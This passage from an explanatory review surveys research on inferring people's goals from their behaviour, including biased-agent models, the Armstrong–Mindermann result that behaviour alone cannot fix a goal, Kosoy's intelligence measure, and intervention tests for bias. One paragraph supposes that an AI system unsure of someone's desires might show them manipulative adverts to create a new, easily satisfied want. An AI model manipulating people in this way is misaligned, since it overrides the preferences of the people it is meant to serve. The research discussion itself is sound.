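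An observer can work backwards from a diner's path to their preferences. The first diner must value the café more than a donut, or they would have gone to the nearer shop. But they can't value it so much more that they could have resisted the donuts. With the numbers above, the café must be worth between 8.6 and 12. The second diner's path narrows this range to between 10.3 and 12, since a diner who valued the café at more than 12 could have walked past the donuts safely. The model in Evans and colleagues' paper reaches the same kind of conclusion without being given k or the value of a donut. From the first path, it infers either that the diner's choices are very noisy or that the diner is naive and moderately prefers the café.

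The long route also passes a noodle shop. If that shop is closed, the second diner may have wanted noodles, found it closed and settled for the café. This explanation works only if the diner expected the shop to be open and liked noodles a lot. If the diner already knew it was closed, the walk is no evidence of whether they like noodles. The same path therefore fits both a false belief and an effort to avoid temptation. Observing another trip could help distinguish the two, since a diner who has learned that the noodle shop is closed has no reason to go that way again except to avoid the donuts.

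In another example, the observer sees the diner make three trips, two to a donut shop and one by the long route to the café. An observer who counted visits would conclude that the diner prefers donuts. A version of the model without hyperbolic discounting gives the same answer and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the diner prefers the café, because a café-lover who is prone to temptation could have made all three trips, while a donut-lover has little reason to take the long route. The probability is higher if the observer assumes from the start that very noisy behaviour is unlikely. Still, 0.59 is not far from even odds, so the model mainly adds doubt about whether the diner prefers donuts.

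### Do people reason this way?

Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people each saw one of the two paths. They knew that the diner was familiar with the area, and they had seen two earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. They rated four explanations, and found it more plausible that the first diner had given in to temptation and that the second had avoided it than that the diner wanted, for example, variety or a long walk.

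In the second experiment, participants had none of this background and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the first path and 40 for the second. Temptation now ranked below false beliefs and simple preferences. For example, some participants suggested that the first diner did not know about the nearer donut shop, or liked the other one better. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest in the model and among the participants. Temptation was less likely in the model because it explains the path only if the café's value falls within a narrow range.

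In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 27 of them (54 per cent) inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 59 per cent. That result is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. But if people had just counted visits, nearly all of them would have chosen donuts, so many must have taken the detour into account.

As in the food-truck experiments, agreement with human judges does not show that the inferences were right. Evans and colleagues call for other ways to evaluate such models.

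### Broken promises and rare disasters

In slides for a talk on this work, Evans and colleagues apply the method to someone who promises to comment on a friend's paper and never does. Commenting gives the person a utility of −1 once, and then R on each remaining day of an eight-day period. A consistent agent would comment if R were above about 1/6, so an observer who assumes consistency infers that R is low and that the promise was a random mistake.

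But suppose R is 0.5 and the agent is naive, with k = 1. Putting the work off until tomorrow makes the effort seem half as great, a gain of 0.5, and loses one day's benefit, worth only 0.25 after discounting. The next day the agent makes the same comparison and delays again. An observer who allows for this possibility still infers a low value of R, but a higher one than before.

The slides also describe a hiker who chooses the taller and more spectacular of two peaks despite a small risk of disaster. An observer who assumes that the hiker weighed this risk fully must conclude that the hiker thinks the view is worth it. But the hiker may have judged the climb by imagining a few ways it could go. Someone who imagines ten climbs will miss a 1 in 100 disaster about 90 per cent of the time. The choice may then reveal more about how the hiker thinks about risk than how much they like the view.

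### Predicting mistakes without naming the bias

Each of these biases needs its own model, and it is hard to write a single model that covers them all. The online post *What are biases, anyway?* explains that "bias" covers formally different kinds of object, so none of the post's toy models seems universal. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan avoid the problem by assuming only that people are consistent, whatever the reason for their mistakes.

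Their example is a person who can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest, but the person takes route A four days in a row. If the observer knows that the person only wants a short walk, noisy rationality still predicts route B on the fifth day. It treats each choice as an independent random draw that depends only on the current state, so it doesn't use earlier mistakes to predict later ones.

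Laidlaw and Dragan apply the exponential formula to whole policies instead:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is the total reward the person can expect from following it. The observer starts with this distribution and updates it by Bayes' rule after each action. Suppose a person has one of two habits, mostly A or mostly B, and follows it 90 per cent of the time. If β = 1 and the B habit has an expected total reward 2 higher, the A habit starts with a probability of 12 per cent. This rises to 55 per cent after one day on route A and to 99.9 per cent after four days.

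The real distribution covers every possible policy, so Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network. The network receives a list of random numbers, and each list makes it follow a different policy. Training pushes the network towards policies that get high reward and differ from one another. The starting distribution also favours policies that nearly always take the same action in the same state, which builds in the assumption that people are consistent.

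"The Boltzmann Policy Distribution" tests the policy distribution on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, noisy rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance. The policy distribution did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate human players, although it had seen no human data except the current game, which lasted about three minutes.

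Part of this result reflects the fact that players were standing still in most of the recorded actions. A version with no information about the players' goals seemed to do well just by predicting that they would stand still. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded those actions, noisy rationality improved but still did worse than the policy distribution. Computer partners trained with the policy distribution also cooperated better than those trained with noisy rationality, although their teammate was a program that imitated people.

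The method requires the observer to know the reward function and assumes that people are close to optimal. Laidlaw and Dragan expect that it could also improve the inference of unknown goals, but they leave this to future work. The formula suggests that repetition would probably mislead an observer less easily. Suppose one of two habits, A or B, is worth 2 more to the person, but the observer does not know which. The person has an 88 per cent chance of having the A habit if A is worth more, and a 12 per cent chance if B is. Even after a thousand walks along route A, the observer has learned only that the person has the A habit, and so is never more than 88 per cent sure that A is better for them. Under noisy rationality, the observer would soon be almost certain, as with the cake and salad.

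### What stays hidden when the observer knows the bias

An observer who knows exactly how an agent discounts, and has seen unlimited behaviour, may still be unable to work out what would be best for it. Since a noisily rational agent's choices reveal only differences in value, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if their action values differ by the same amount for every action in a state:

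Q₂(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) − Φ(s)

Φ(s) can be any number and can vary from state to state. Skalse and Abate prove that this is exactly the ambiguity that remains for noisy versions of the naive and sophisticated agents, when the observer calculates Q as the agent itself would. The ambiguity does little harm for an agent that discounts at a constant rate, because all the remaining reward functions have the same best policy, but for other agents these reward functions can have different best policies.

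The gym shows how. Both people below are naive hyperbolic discounters with k = 1, and going home is worth 0 to each.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for joining | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Later benefit of exercise | 30 | 0 |
| Value of joining, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, after joining | −1 | −1 |
| Undiscounted total for joining and exercising | 13 | 0 |
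| Undiscounted total for joining and going home | −1 | 1 |

The first person would be better off exercising but keeps failing to, while the second likes belonging to a gym and gets nothing from exercise. With β = 1, each joins 73 per cent of the time and then exercises 27 per cent of the time, so an observer cannot tell, however long they watch, which of them would welcome encouragement to exercise.

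Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread. In almost any environment where actions affect what happens next, every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour in the biased agent but has a different best policy under constant-rate discounting. The only exception is when the agent discounts the next step at exactly the constant rate. Their proofs mostly concern tasks that end after a limited number of steps. A related theorem covers agents that ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps, but guarantees the problem only in some environments.

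A new kind of choice can help. Suppose the gym also sells a membership that obliges people to exercise. The first person is indifferent between the two memberships, because they expect to exercise anyway. The second prefers the ordinary one, which is worth 1 to them at the start, while the other is worth 0.5.

### More biases, more explanations

So far, the observer has known the form of the bias or considered only a short list of possible biases. Adding a bias to the list can prevent a wrong conclusion about the agent's goals, but it also gives the observer another way to explain the same choices.

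An agent that leaves a task until just before the deadline may be biased, or it may have been waiting for a convenient day. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, study this problem with a simpler form of present bias that multiplies the value of everything after today by one extra factor, where 1 means no bias. They compare two people who have 30 days to pay a parking fine and who find paying more inconvenient on some days than on others. One has no bias and the other has a factor of 0.8, but with suitably chosen levels of inconvenience, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than half a percentage point.

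Heidhues and Strack prove that this problem is general. If the chance of completing the task never falls as the deadline approaches, then for any degree of bias, some distribution of daily costs and benefits explains the timing perfectly, whether the agent is sophisticated or fully naive. Economists usually assume a particular shape for this distribution, and that assumption can determine the answer. In one example, the agent has no bias, and the observer knows the average and spread of the payoffs but guesses the wrong shape. The estimated factor then ranges from 0.82 to 0.56, depending on the guess. The extreme value distribution produces the strongest false bias, and Rawat and Rust explain that economists use this same distribution to derive the noisy rationality formula.

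It helps if the observer also knows how much the agent would pay each day to keep the option of waiting. In the same example, five days of this information reveal almost nothing about the bias, but twenty days are enough to estimate it closely if the observer already knows how the agent discounts over the long run.

Even in choices between dated sums of money, what looks like present bias could come from difficulty in working out what the sums are worth. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked 500 people to value both delayed payments and immediate payments that took some calculation. Instead of $50 in 12 months, for example, people had to value $50 shrunk 12 times by 4 per cent, which comes to about $31. Although these payments involved no delay, people undervalued sums that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times, which is the hyperbolic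 pattern. A standard analysis of these answers gives a present-bias factor of 0.85. People who made larger errors in this task also tended to look more hyperbolic when the delays were real, with a correlation of 0.34.

Much of what looks like temptation in such experiments may therefore be difficulty with the arithmetic. Enke and colleagues find that an observer can avoid confusing the two by delaying both payments by the same amount and seeing whether the choice changes. The test with $100 and $110 does this, but fitting a curve to many different delays does not.

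In other models, the mistake has a different source. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) treats a person as two decision systems, and shows that an observer who assumes a single rational one can infer the wrong goals. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) allows for five flaws at once: discounting, planning only one step ahead, imprecise choice, a habit of repeating the last action, and random lapses. Some of these overlap. In this model, an agent that gives the future no weight makes the same choices as one that plans only one step ahead.

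Abels and colleagues had language models play three games about sharing resources, and estimated the models' flaws and preferences together. Allowing for the flaws improved predictions of choices not used in the fitting, and a model of their choices fitted to one game had some predictive value in the others. Testing across games is a good way to catch an explanation that fits only the choices it was designed for, but it cannot separate two explanations that predict the same choices in every game.

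## Can behaviour alone tell a strange goal from a bad plan?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, let the agent have any planner, instead of adding biases to a list one at a time. They also assume that the observer knows the environment and what the agent would do in every possible situation, so watching the agent longer would teach the observer nothing. The observer only has to work out which parts of the agent's policy come from its goals and which come from bad planning.

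### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent as a *planner-reward pair*, written (p, R). The planner p turns the reward function R into a policy. A pair is *compatible* with the policy π that the observer sees if:

p(R) = π

Suppose an agent always picks A over B. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Explanation | Planner | Reward for A | Reward for B |
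|---|---|---|---|
| It is rational and wants A | Picks the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 |
| It is anti-rational and wants B | Picks the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 |
| It wants nothing and is wired to pick A | Picks A whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

All three predict that the agent will keep picking A. But someone who wants to help should bring A to the rational agent and B to the anti-rational one, and needn't bring the wired one anything.

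Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which p(R) = π, because p can be the planner that returns π for every reward function. An observer can therefore infer the goal only if it already knows something about the planner.

Inverse reinforcement learning has other known ambiguities, but more data can remove the important ones. For example, a reward function might add 9 points for turning left into a corridor and subtract 10 for the next step out of it. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the later loss is worth 9 at the time of the turn, so the two changes cancel and the agent behaves as if neither existed. If someone rebuilds the house so that turning left leads elsewhere, the 9 points no longer cancel, and the agent's behaviour shows whether its reward function includes them. Rawat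 and Rust cite a proof that watching an agent in two environments that work differently enough determines its rewards up to a constant.

That proof assumes the observer knows how the agent plans. Without that knowledge, moving the agent that picks A to a new environment doesn't show whether it is rational or is anti-rational with the opposite goal, because both kinds of agent make the same choices in every environment.

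### How badly a helper can do

An observer that can't identify the goal might still look for a safe way to help. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Tom Everitt and colleagues, 2017) proves a limit on this. Whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function gives that policy at least half of the greatest regret any policy could have. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result to goal inference.

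The proof uses the fact that every reward function has an opposite. Let R be the reward function with the widest range between the best possible total, M, and the worst, m. If the helper's policy earns G under R, its regret is M − G. Under −R, the best possible total is −m and the policy earns −G, so its regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m, the greatest regret possible, so at least one is at least half that maximum.

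*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) illustrates the bound with two states, only one of which has value. A helper that doesn't know which state has value can do no better in the worst case than alternate between them, which loses half the attainable value.

This is a worst case, and a helper may have good reason to think it unlikely. If only one agent in a million is anti-rational, bringing A is a good bet. But the figure of one in a million is a belief about planners. Bayes' rule needs it as an input:

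P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) × P(p)

Without P(p), the probability of each planner, the observer cannot say how strongly the behaviour supports any goal.

The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to define. Suppose an AI system shows someone a manipulative advert and they buy the product. They may be rational and want the product whenever they have seen such an advert, or they may never have wanted it and the advert made them plan badly. Both explanations fit the purchase. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system unsure which is right might manipulate people even if it gave the first explanation a low probability, provided the new desire was easy enough to satisfy.

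### Why the simplest explanation is not enough

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. A common measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. An observer could choose the planner-reward pair with the shortest such program among those that fit the behaviour.

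Unfortunately, some useless pairs are very short. Armstrong and Mindermann call them *degenerate*, and they are the three explanations of picking A, extended to a whole policy:

- The wired pair stores the entire policy in the planner and sets every reward to zero.
- The greedy pair stores it in the reward function, which gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else. The planner just takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
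- The anti-greedy pair reverses the sign of the greedy pair's rewards and has a planner that takes the action with the lowest one.

Suppose the shortest program for someone's policy is 1,000,000 bits long. Any compatible pair produces that policy once you add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function. If the instruction takes 50 bits, no compatible pair can be shorter than 999,950 bits, because adding the instruction would then give a program for the policy shorter than 1,000,000 bits. Turning the policy into a degenerate pair might take another 100 bits, for a total of 1,000,100. The degenerate pairs are therefore at most 150 bits longer than the shortest compatible pair.

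The sign of the goal causes a separate problem. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that:

(−p)(−R) = p(R)

Every sensible pair of planner and goal therefore has a counterpart with the opposite goal that produces exactly the same behaviour and takes only two extra minus signs to write. For the canteen customer who takes cake 8 times in 10, the noisy rationality model fits equally well whether β = 1 and they value cake 1.39 more than salad, or β = −1 and they value salad 1.39 more than cake. Observers rule out the second explanation only because they assume from the start that β is positive.

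Changing the definition of simplicity doesn't seem to help. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the wired pair, which is as fast as the policy. The greedy planner appears to run the whole policy once for each available action, but it can include a shortcut that recognises this kind of reward function and runs the policy only once. Requiring a simple reward function doesn't help either, because the wired pair has the simplest one possible, and requiring a simple planner fails because the greedy pair's planner is equally simple. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but not mixtures that use the wired pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others.

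### Testing the argument

The proof about simplicity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is written as the single symbol 0 and every other pair is enormously long. So Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which short programs can turn any pair into its degenerate versions or its twin. Ordinary languages seem to qualify, because the greedy planner needs only a loop that looks for the largest number. But defining a reasonable language in general is an old, unsolved problem.

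A more serious weakness is that Occam's razor might still pick out the sensible pair even if the degenerate pairs are nearly the shortest. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability, so if the sensible pair were the shortest and a degenerate pair were 20 bits longer, the degenerate pair would start out about a million times less likely. To show that Occam's razor fails, Armstrong and Mindermann need the sensible pair to be clearly longer than the degenerate ones, which they only conjecture.

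Their first reason is that human bias is complicated. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair has to describe how large this effect is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. Judgements vary between cultures, and some people change their minds about a choice when someone argues with them. A pair that matches one person's judgements must therefore include many details that the policy doesn't settle. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to separate goals from mistakes and haven't found one.

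A critic replied online that these reasons show only that the sensible pair is complex, while the argument works only if the pair is more complex than the policy. People's behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program for it might work by computing what someone wants and how they plan. The critic added that the argument would also undermine physics, where a degenerate theory could consist of an empty initial universe and a single law that lists everything that happens.

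Armstrong answered that physicists try to predict events, which corresponds to finding the policy, and his observer already has the policy. He also argued that a sensible pair determines how biased every action is, and nobody knows a short way to compute this from the policy. But if the shortest program for the policy already contains the sensible pair, getting the information about bias would take no extra code. Neither side can settle this without knowing what the shortest program looks like.

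The problem of the opposite twin remains despite this objection. Engineers often write goals as costs to minimise instead of rewards to maximise. Formally, this is the flipped pair, and it is harmless only because everyone knows the numbers are costs. Which version has a description a few bits shorter depends on the language used to write it, so description length is poor evidence of what the agent wants.

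Another reader objected that a real person who competently pursues good outcomes must differ from one who incompetently pursues bad ones. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, replies that saying someone has a preference is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. People share an evolved capacity for empathy, so they interpret each other in similar ways, which makes the interpretation feel like a fact. A superintelligent AI without that capacity could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they were fully rational. Someone who thinks that desires are real states of the brain will reject this and will want to look for them in the brain.

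### Looking inside the agent

The theorems concern policies, and two programs can produce the same policy in different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win the money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his manner that he does have them.

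Reading the code of Alice's algorithm could settle the question, because the two possible programs differ. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if that chance is above 50 per cent. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50 per cent.

Inspecting an agent's program reveals its goal only if the parts are what their names suggest, and neurons don't come with names. Even with someone's complete source code, an observer could label the "preferences" as "beliefs", or label one huge component as the planner and leave almost nothing for the goal. Still, internal evidence can distinguish agents that behave identically. It might also reveal a desire that never affects what the agent does, for example because other parts of its mind always block it.

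### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which favour one planner-reward pair over another when both produce the same policy. An observer can't learn these assumptions from behaviour, because the competing pairs predict the same behaviour.

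Noisy rationality with a positive β and a short list of permitted biases are both such assumptions. The online post *Normative assumptions* considers another, that expressions of regret are true. Suppose someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. They say they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the iPhone. An observer who assumes that such statements are honest can infer that the person prefers the sword.

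The person could still be anti-rational. They might want the sword, intend to lie about it, and fail so badly that they tell the truth. To test this, the observer can let them influence which gift they get. If they try to get the sword and then say they are happy with it, they are probably rational. Over many such tests, simplicity again helps to tell the two apart, because treating the person as anti-rational would require a separate explanation for each kind of action.

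But regret is not always sincere. People praise unwanted presents in front of the relative who gave them, and someone who regrets every decision reveals nothing about any of them. An observer could ask people when their regret is genuine, or look for its physical signs, but would have to trust those answers or signs. A sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, considers other things people say, as well as their emotions and the stories they tell about themselves. Armstrong has also suggested assuming that preferences change more slowly than beliefs, and that a red face and shouting mean anger.

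*Normative assumptions* treats these assumptions as part of the definition of what someone wants, so we can only ask whether they define it well. Someone who believes that desires are facts about the brain would instead treat the assumptions as hypotheses that might be wrong. Either way, the assumptions have to come from somewhere other than the policy.

### Christiano's easy problem

Paul Christiano raised a similar worry without proving a theorem. In his *easy goal inference problem*, an observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The observer has to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

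His main reason is that a model of human error may be as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. He also doubts that people are rational agents with some mistakes added. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be "reproductive success", which isn't what we wanted to find out. With a mature science of the mind, we might conclude that the question was badly posed.

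Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow settings, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company, where it is much less clear what a perfect decision would be.

One reader proposed modelling people as agents with limited computation. If someone will be hurt unless they correctly say whether a distant digit of pi is even, a wrong answer shows that they couldn't work out the digit, not that they wanted to be hurt. Christiano agreed that people are limited in some way like this, but replied that it is hard to say how. The reader's method needs a prior over goals and methods of reasoning, and a good prior would already contain most of the solution.

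Another reader thought that a helper might need to understand only the few human limitations that could lead to catastrophe. This would avoid much of the problem, since the helper wouldn't have to know whether someone would rather have a city like New York or one like Jakarta. Christiano himself prefers to use the person's policy to guide a process of deliberation, without trying to extract a hidden goal.

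### Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence

Vanessa Kosoy, the researcher whose measure inspired Audere's ratio, thinks that behaviour can reveal more than this. Her idea is that a goal explains a policy well if the goal is easy to describe but hard to achieve as well as the policy does. For a goal U and beliefs ζ (zeta), the score is:

g = (cost of the cheapest policy that does at least as well as the agent) − (cost of describing U) − (cost of describing ζ)

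The agent's *goal-directed intelligence* is the highest score that any combination of goal and beliefs can give it. In one version, "cost" is the length of the shortest program. Another adds the logarithms of the program's running time and memory use. Because of the logarithm, searching through every string of n bits adds about as much to this total as writing n bits into the program.

Suppose it costs 2,000 bits to describe chess, a player's opponents and the goal of winning. If the cheapest program that wins as often as this player costs 10,000 bits, the goal of winning scores 8,000. The degenerate explanations do much worse:

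| Proposed goal | Why it scores badly |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the wired pair) | Every policy does equally well, including one that always makes the first legal move |
| Making exactly the moves the player makes (the greedy pair) | Describing the goal costs about as much as the player's policy |
| Losing (the flipped twin) | A program that resigns at once loses at least as often |

The measure therefore separates winning from losing, which simplicity alone could not do. The choice of programming language changes scores only by a fixed amount, so it matters less for agents with very high scores.

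This success depends on assuming that the agent is competent. The measure covers only goals that the agent serves well, so it excludes an anti-rational agent by definition. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this is a normative assumption. It seems mild for a strong chess player, since someone trying to lose would be very unlikely to play so well, but the player's policy still doesn't prove that the assumption is true.

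An agent can score highly without being optimal, as a mediocre chess player does if no simple program wins as often. The measure works less well for people who reliably fail at something simple. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit does worse at quitting than a program that does nothing, so the smoking counts as evidence against their wanting to quit. Evidence that they care about their health would have to come from their other behaviour. The measure also allows for false beliefs, with a penalty for describing them, so different combinations of beliefs and values can still explain the same behaviour.

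Kosoy conjectured that sufficiently intelligent agents have well-defined goals, meaning that a policy that is best for one high-scoring goal would be nearly best for any other high-scoring goal. She later thought her formal statement was false, though a different version might work. A commenter objected that two goals could still share the same best policy. Kosoy answered that the observer doesn't need to identify the exact goal if it can find behaviour that serves that goal. The observer might watch an agent that does the best it can with little computation, then work out what the agent would do with more. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) outlines a still-hypothetical protocol by which an AI system would learn its user's values and act on them.

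### Limiting how bad the agent can be

An observer can assume less than a full model of the planner. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit, ε, on how much reward each agent loses by not acting optimally. If an agent picks A and ε is 0.1, B can be better than A by at most 0.1, however the agent plans, which rules out the anti-rational agent that values B much more than A.

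The limit on loss requires a fixed scale for rewards, because shrinking every reward also shrinks every loss. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues require the rewards for all actions in all states to be non-negative and add up to 1. With several agents, the observer keeps only the reward functions under which each agent's loss stays within its limit, so adding an agent can only narrow the set.

Their theorems bound the *mismatch*, which is the most that truly optimal behaviour could lose under any reward function still in the set. If a mixture of the agents visits states and takes actions almost as an optimal agent would, then:

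mismatch ≤ (distance between the mixture and optimal behaviour) + (average limit in the mixture)

A second theorem applies even if no agent is nearly optimal. Suppose that, under some correct reward function, one agent loses almost as much as its limit allows. Any wrong reward function that widens the gap from optimal will then push this agent's loss over the limit. If the agents' weaknesses differ enough that every seriously wrong reward function pushes at least one of them over its limit, the mismatch is small.

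Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues tested this in a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals. In one version, each new agent knew how to use one more portal than the last. In the other, each agent knew how to use only one and walked past the other 19. The table shows how much optimal behaviour would lose under the inferred rewards (lower is better), averaged over 20 maps.

| Agents | Method | 1 agent | 20 agents |
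|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Limits on loss | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Noisy rationality | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Limits on loss | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Noisy rationality | 0.564 | 0.550 |

When each agent knew one portal, assuming noisy rationality hardly improved the results, because an observer who assumes it tends to infer high rewards for whatever agents do most often. Modelling the agents' limits let the observer combine what each of the 20 poor agents did well.

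They also trained a small language model on examples from five simulated agents, each limited to one of five arithmetic tools. The model preferred a correct answer to a nearly correct one 75 per cent of the time. Noisy rationality averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

All of these agents were artificial, and the observer had to be given the limits. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward function. When nobody knows the right limits, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. Even correct limits never rule out the possibility that an agent wants nothing, because all behaviour is equally good when all rewards are equal. The method therefore chooses the reward function that best separates the agents from a policy assumed to be worse, which is another normative assumption.

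### Intervening instead of watching

An observer can also change what happens to an agent and see how it reacts. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail. At each step, the user randomly draws a success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest rate. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

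Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal on 40 per cent of visits. A biased diner remembers every good meal correctly, but also remembers half of the bad ones as good. To this diner, 70 per cent of the meals seem good. In general, if μ is the true success rate, u the chance of seeing a success as a success, and v the chance of seeing a failure as one, the apparent rate is:

ν = u × μ + v × (1 − μ)

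An unbiased diner whose restaurant really is good 70 per cent of the time has the same kind of experiences as the biased diner, forms the same beliefs and makes the same choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that if the two start with the same beliefs, they produce identical patterns of choice, however long the observer watches. In simulations of up to 800 choices, several classifiers told biased users from unbiased ones exactly as often as a coin toss would. This result depends on the observer not knowing the environment, since an observer who could also see the meals would soon tell the two diners apart. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does know the environment.

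Intervention can also help detect *confirmation bias*, where the more confident a user is in an option, the more likely they are to see its failures as successes. Such a user can get stuck on a bad option for ever, and in one simulation biased users lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones over 1,000 choices. To test for the bias, the observer makes a favoured option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user then gives up on it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the bias and the initial confidence are strong enough, then after a finite run of failures the observer can identify the user's type from their next choice with as little error as it wants.

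In the main simulation, users initially expected the favoured option to succeed 83 per cent of the time and its rivals 33 and 38 per cent. After 16 failures, an unbiased user's estimate for the favoured option fell to 23 per cent. Those 16 failures separated the two types of user almost completely, although the proof guaranteed this only after 260. A gentler version let users choose freely and made the favoured option fail only when they picked it. It took 27 rounds but imposed 40 per cent fewer failures on unbiased users.

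These users were extremely biased, with less than a 3 in 10,000 chance of noticing the first failure. Weaker biases are harder to detect, and Biechy and colleagues have not tested the method on people. They note that 16 failures in a row could drive real users away, and they want a strict ban on fabricating results. Safe tests would instead show consenting people counter-evidence they can verify, when little is at stake.

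The two proofs also concern different biases. Forced failures don't expose a user who overlooks some successes but always recognises failures. Whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias is still unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies when the observer intervenes, because a complete policy already includes the agent's response to every intervention. The test works because the observer considers only two types of user, both of whom want the option to succeed. If the observer also considered a diner who likes the restaurant for its view, 16 bad meals in a row would not show whether that diner was biased.

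## How much harm does a wrong model of the agent do?

Every model of an agent is wrong somewhere, but some errors do far more damage than others. Suppose a canteen customer chooses cake over salad 8 times in 10. If the true β is 1, cake is worth 1.39 more to them than salad. An observer who assumes that β is 5 gets 0.28 instead. The other differences in value also shrink fivefold, so the observer still ranks every dish correctly. But an observer who leaves out temptation can get the ranking backwards and conclude that someone who prefers salad prefers cake.

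A wrong β does some harm when the observer compares an inferred value with something measured independently. If a person's dislike of walking to another canteen for cake measures 0.5, the walk is worthwhile at an inferred value of 1.39 but not at 0.28. Within a single set of inferred values, though, the error only multiplies every value by the same factor.

### Why a good fit is not enough

An observer can check a model's predictions against what the agent does, but can't check the values it infers in the same way. Steinhardt and Evans argue that this makes a misspecified model dangerous, because fitting it to behaviour optimises only for accurate prediction. They discuss models that are wrong about what the agent can do, what it knows and what it is planning.

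The closed café is a case of missing information, which is easier to model than forgetting. Suppose a program infers someone's goals from their keystrokes on a laptop, and the person keeps forgetting passwords and resetting them. Standard models of agents with limited information have no good way to represent someone who forgets some strings of characters and not others, so the program might infer that the person wants to reset passwords. The opposite error happens when the agent knows more than the observer thinks. For example, a driver who has heard that a bridge is closed will take a detour that looks like a mistake.

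Long-term plans make goals harder to infer, partly because most records of behaviour are short snapshots of many people. If two students do different things on the same day, they may have different goals, or they may be at different stages of the same plan. Polls have a similar problem. When a candidate gains 2 points between two polls of different people, 2 per cent of voters may have switched to her, or 6 per cent may have joined her while 4 per cent left. Long records of one person exist, but they often leave out important events. An internet company may log every visit to a set of course notes but miss both the exam and the internship that followed.

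In the example of the person who does a boring task for 99 days, the wrong values lead to wrong predictions only in situations that the data did not cover. If a short cut to the goal opened on day 50, a model that assumes the person loves boring tasks would wrongly predict that they would carry on as before.

Some assumptions precede the inference. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labelling the pilot's blow as an action assumes that reflexes are evidence of what people value.

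### Which errors do the standard models tolerate?

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors are harmless. Let f be the observer's model, which gives a policy for every reward function, and let g be the way the agent really turns rewards into a policy. The agent's true reward function is R*. The observer sees the policy g(R*) and looks for a reward function R′ that explains it:

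f(R′) = g(R*)

The model tolerates the error if every reward function R′ that fits the agent's behaviour is equivalent to the true one, R*. Skalse and Abate assume unlimited data, a model that would give the right answer if it were correct, and behaviour that the model allows. They count R′ and R* as equivalent if both have the same best policies or, by a stricter standard, if both rank all policies in the same order.

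| The observer assumes | Same best policies if | Same ranking of all policies if |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed |
| Noisy rationality | The best action in every state is also the likeliest | Only β is wrong |
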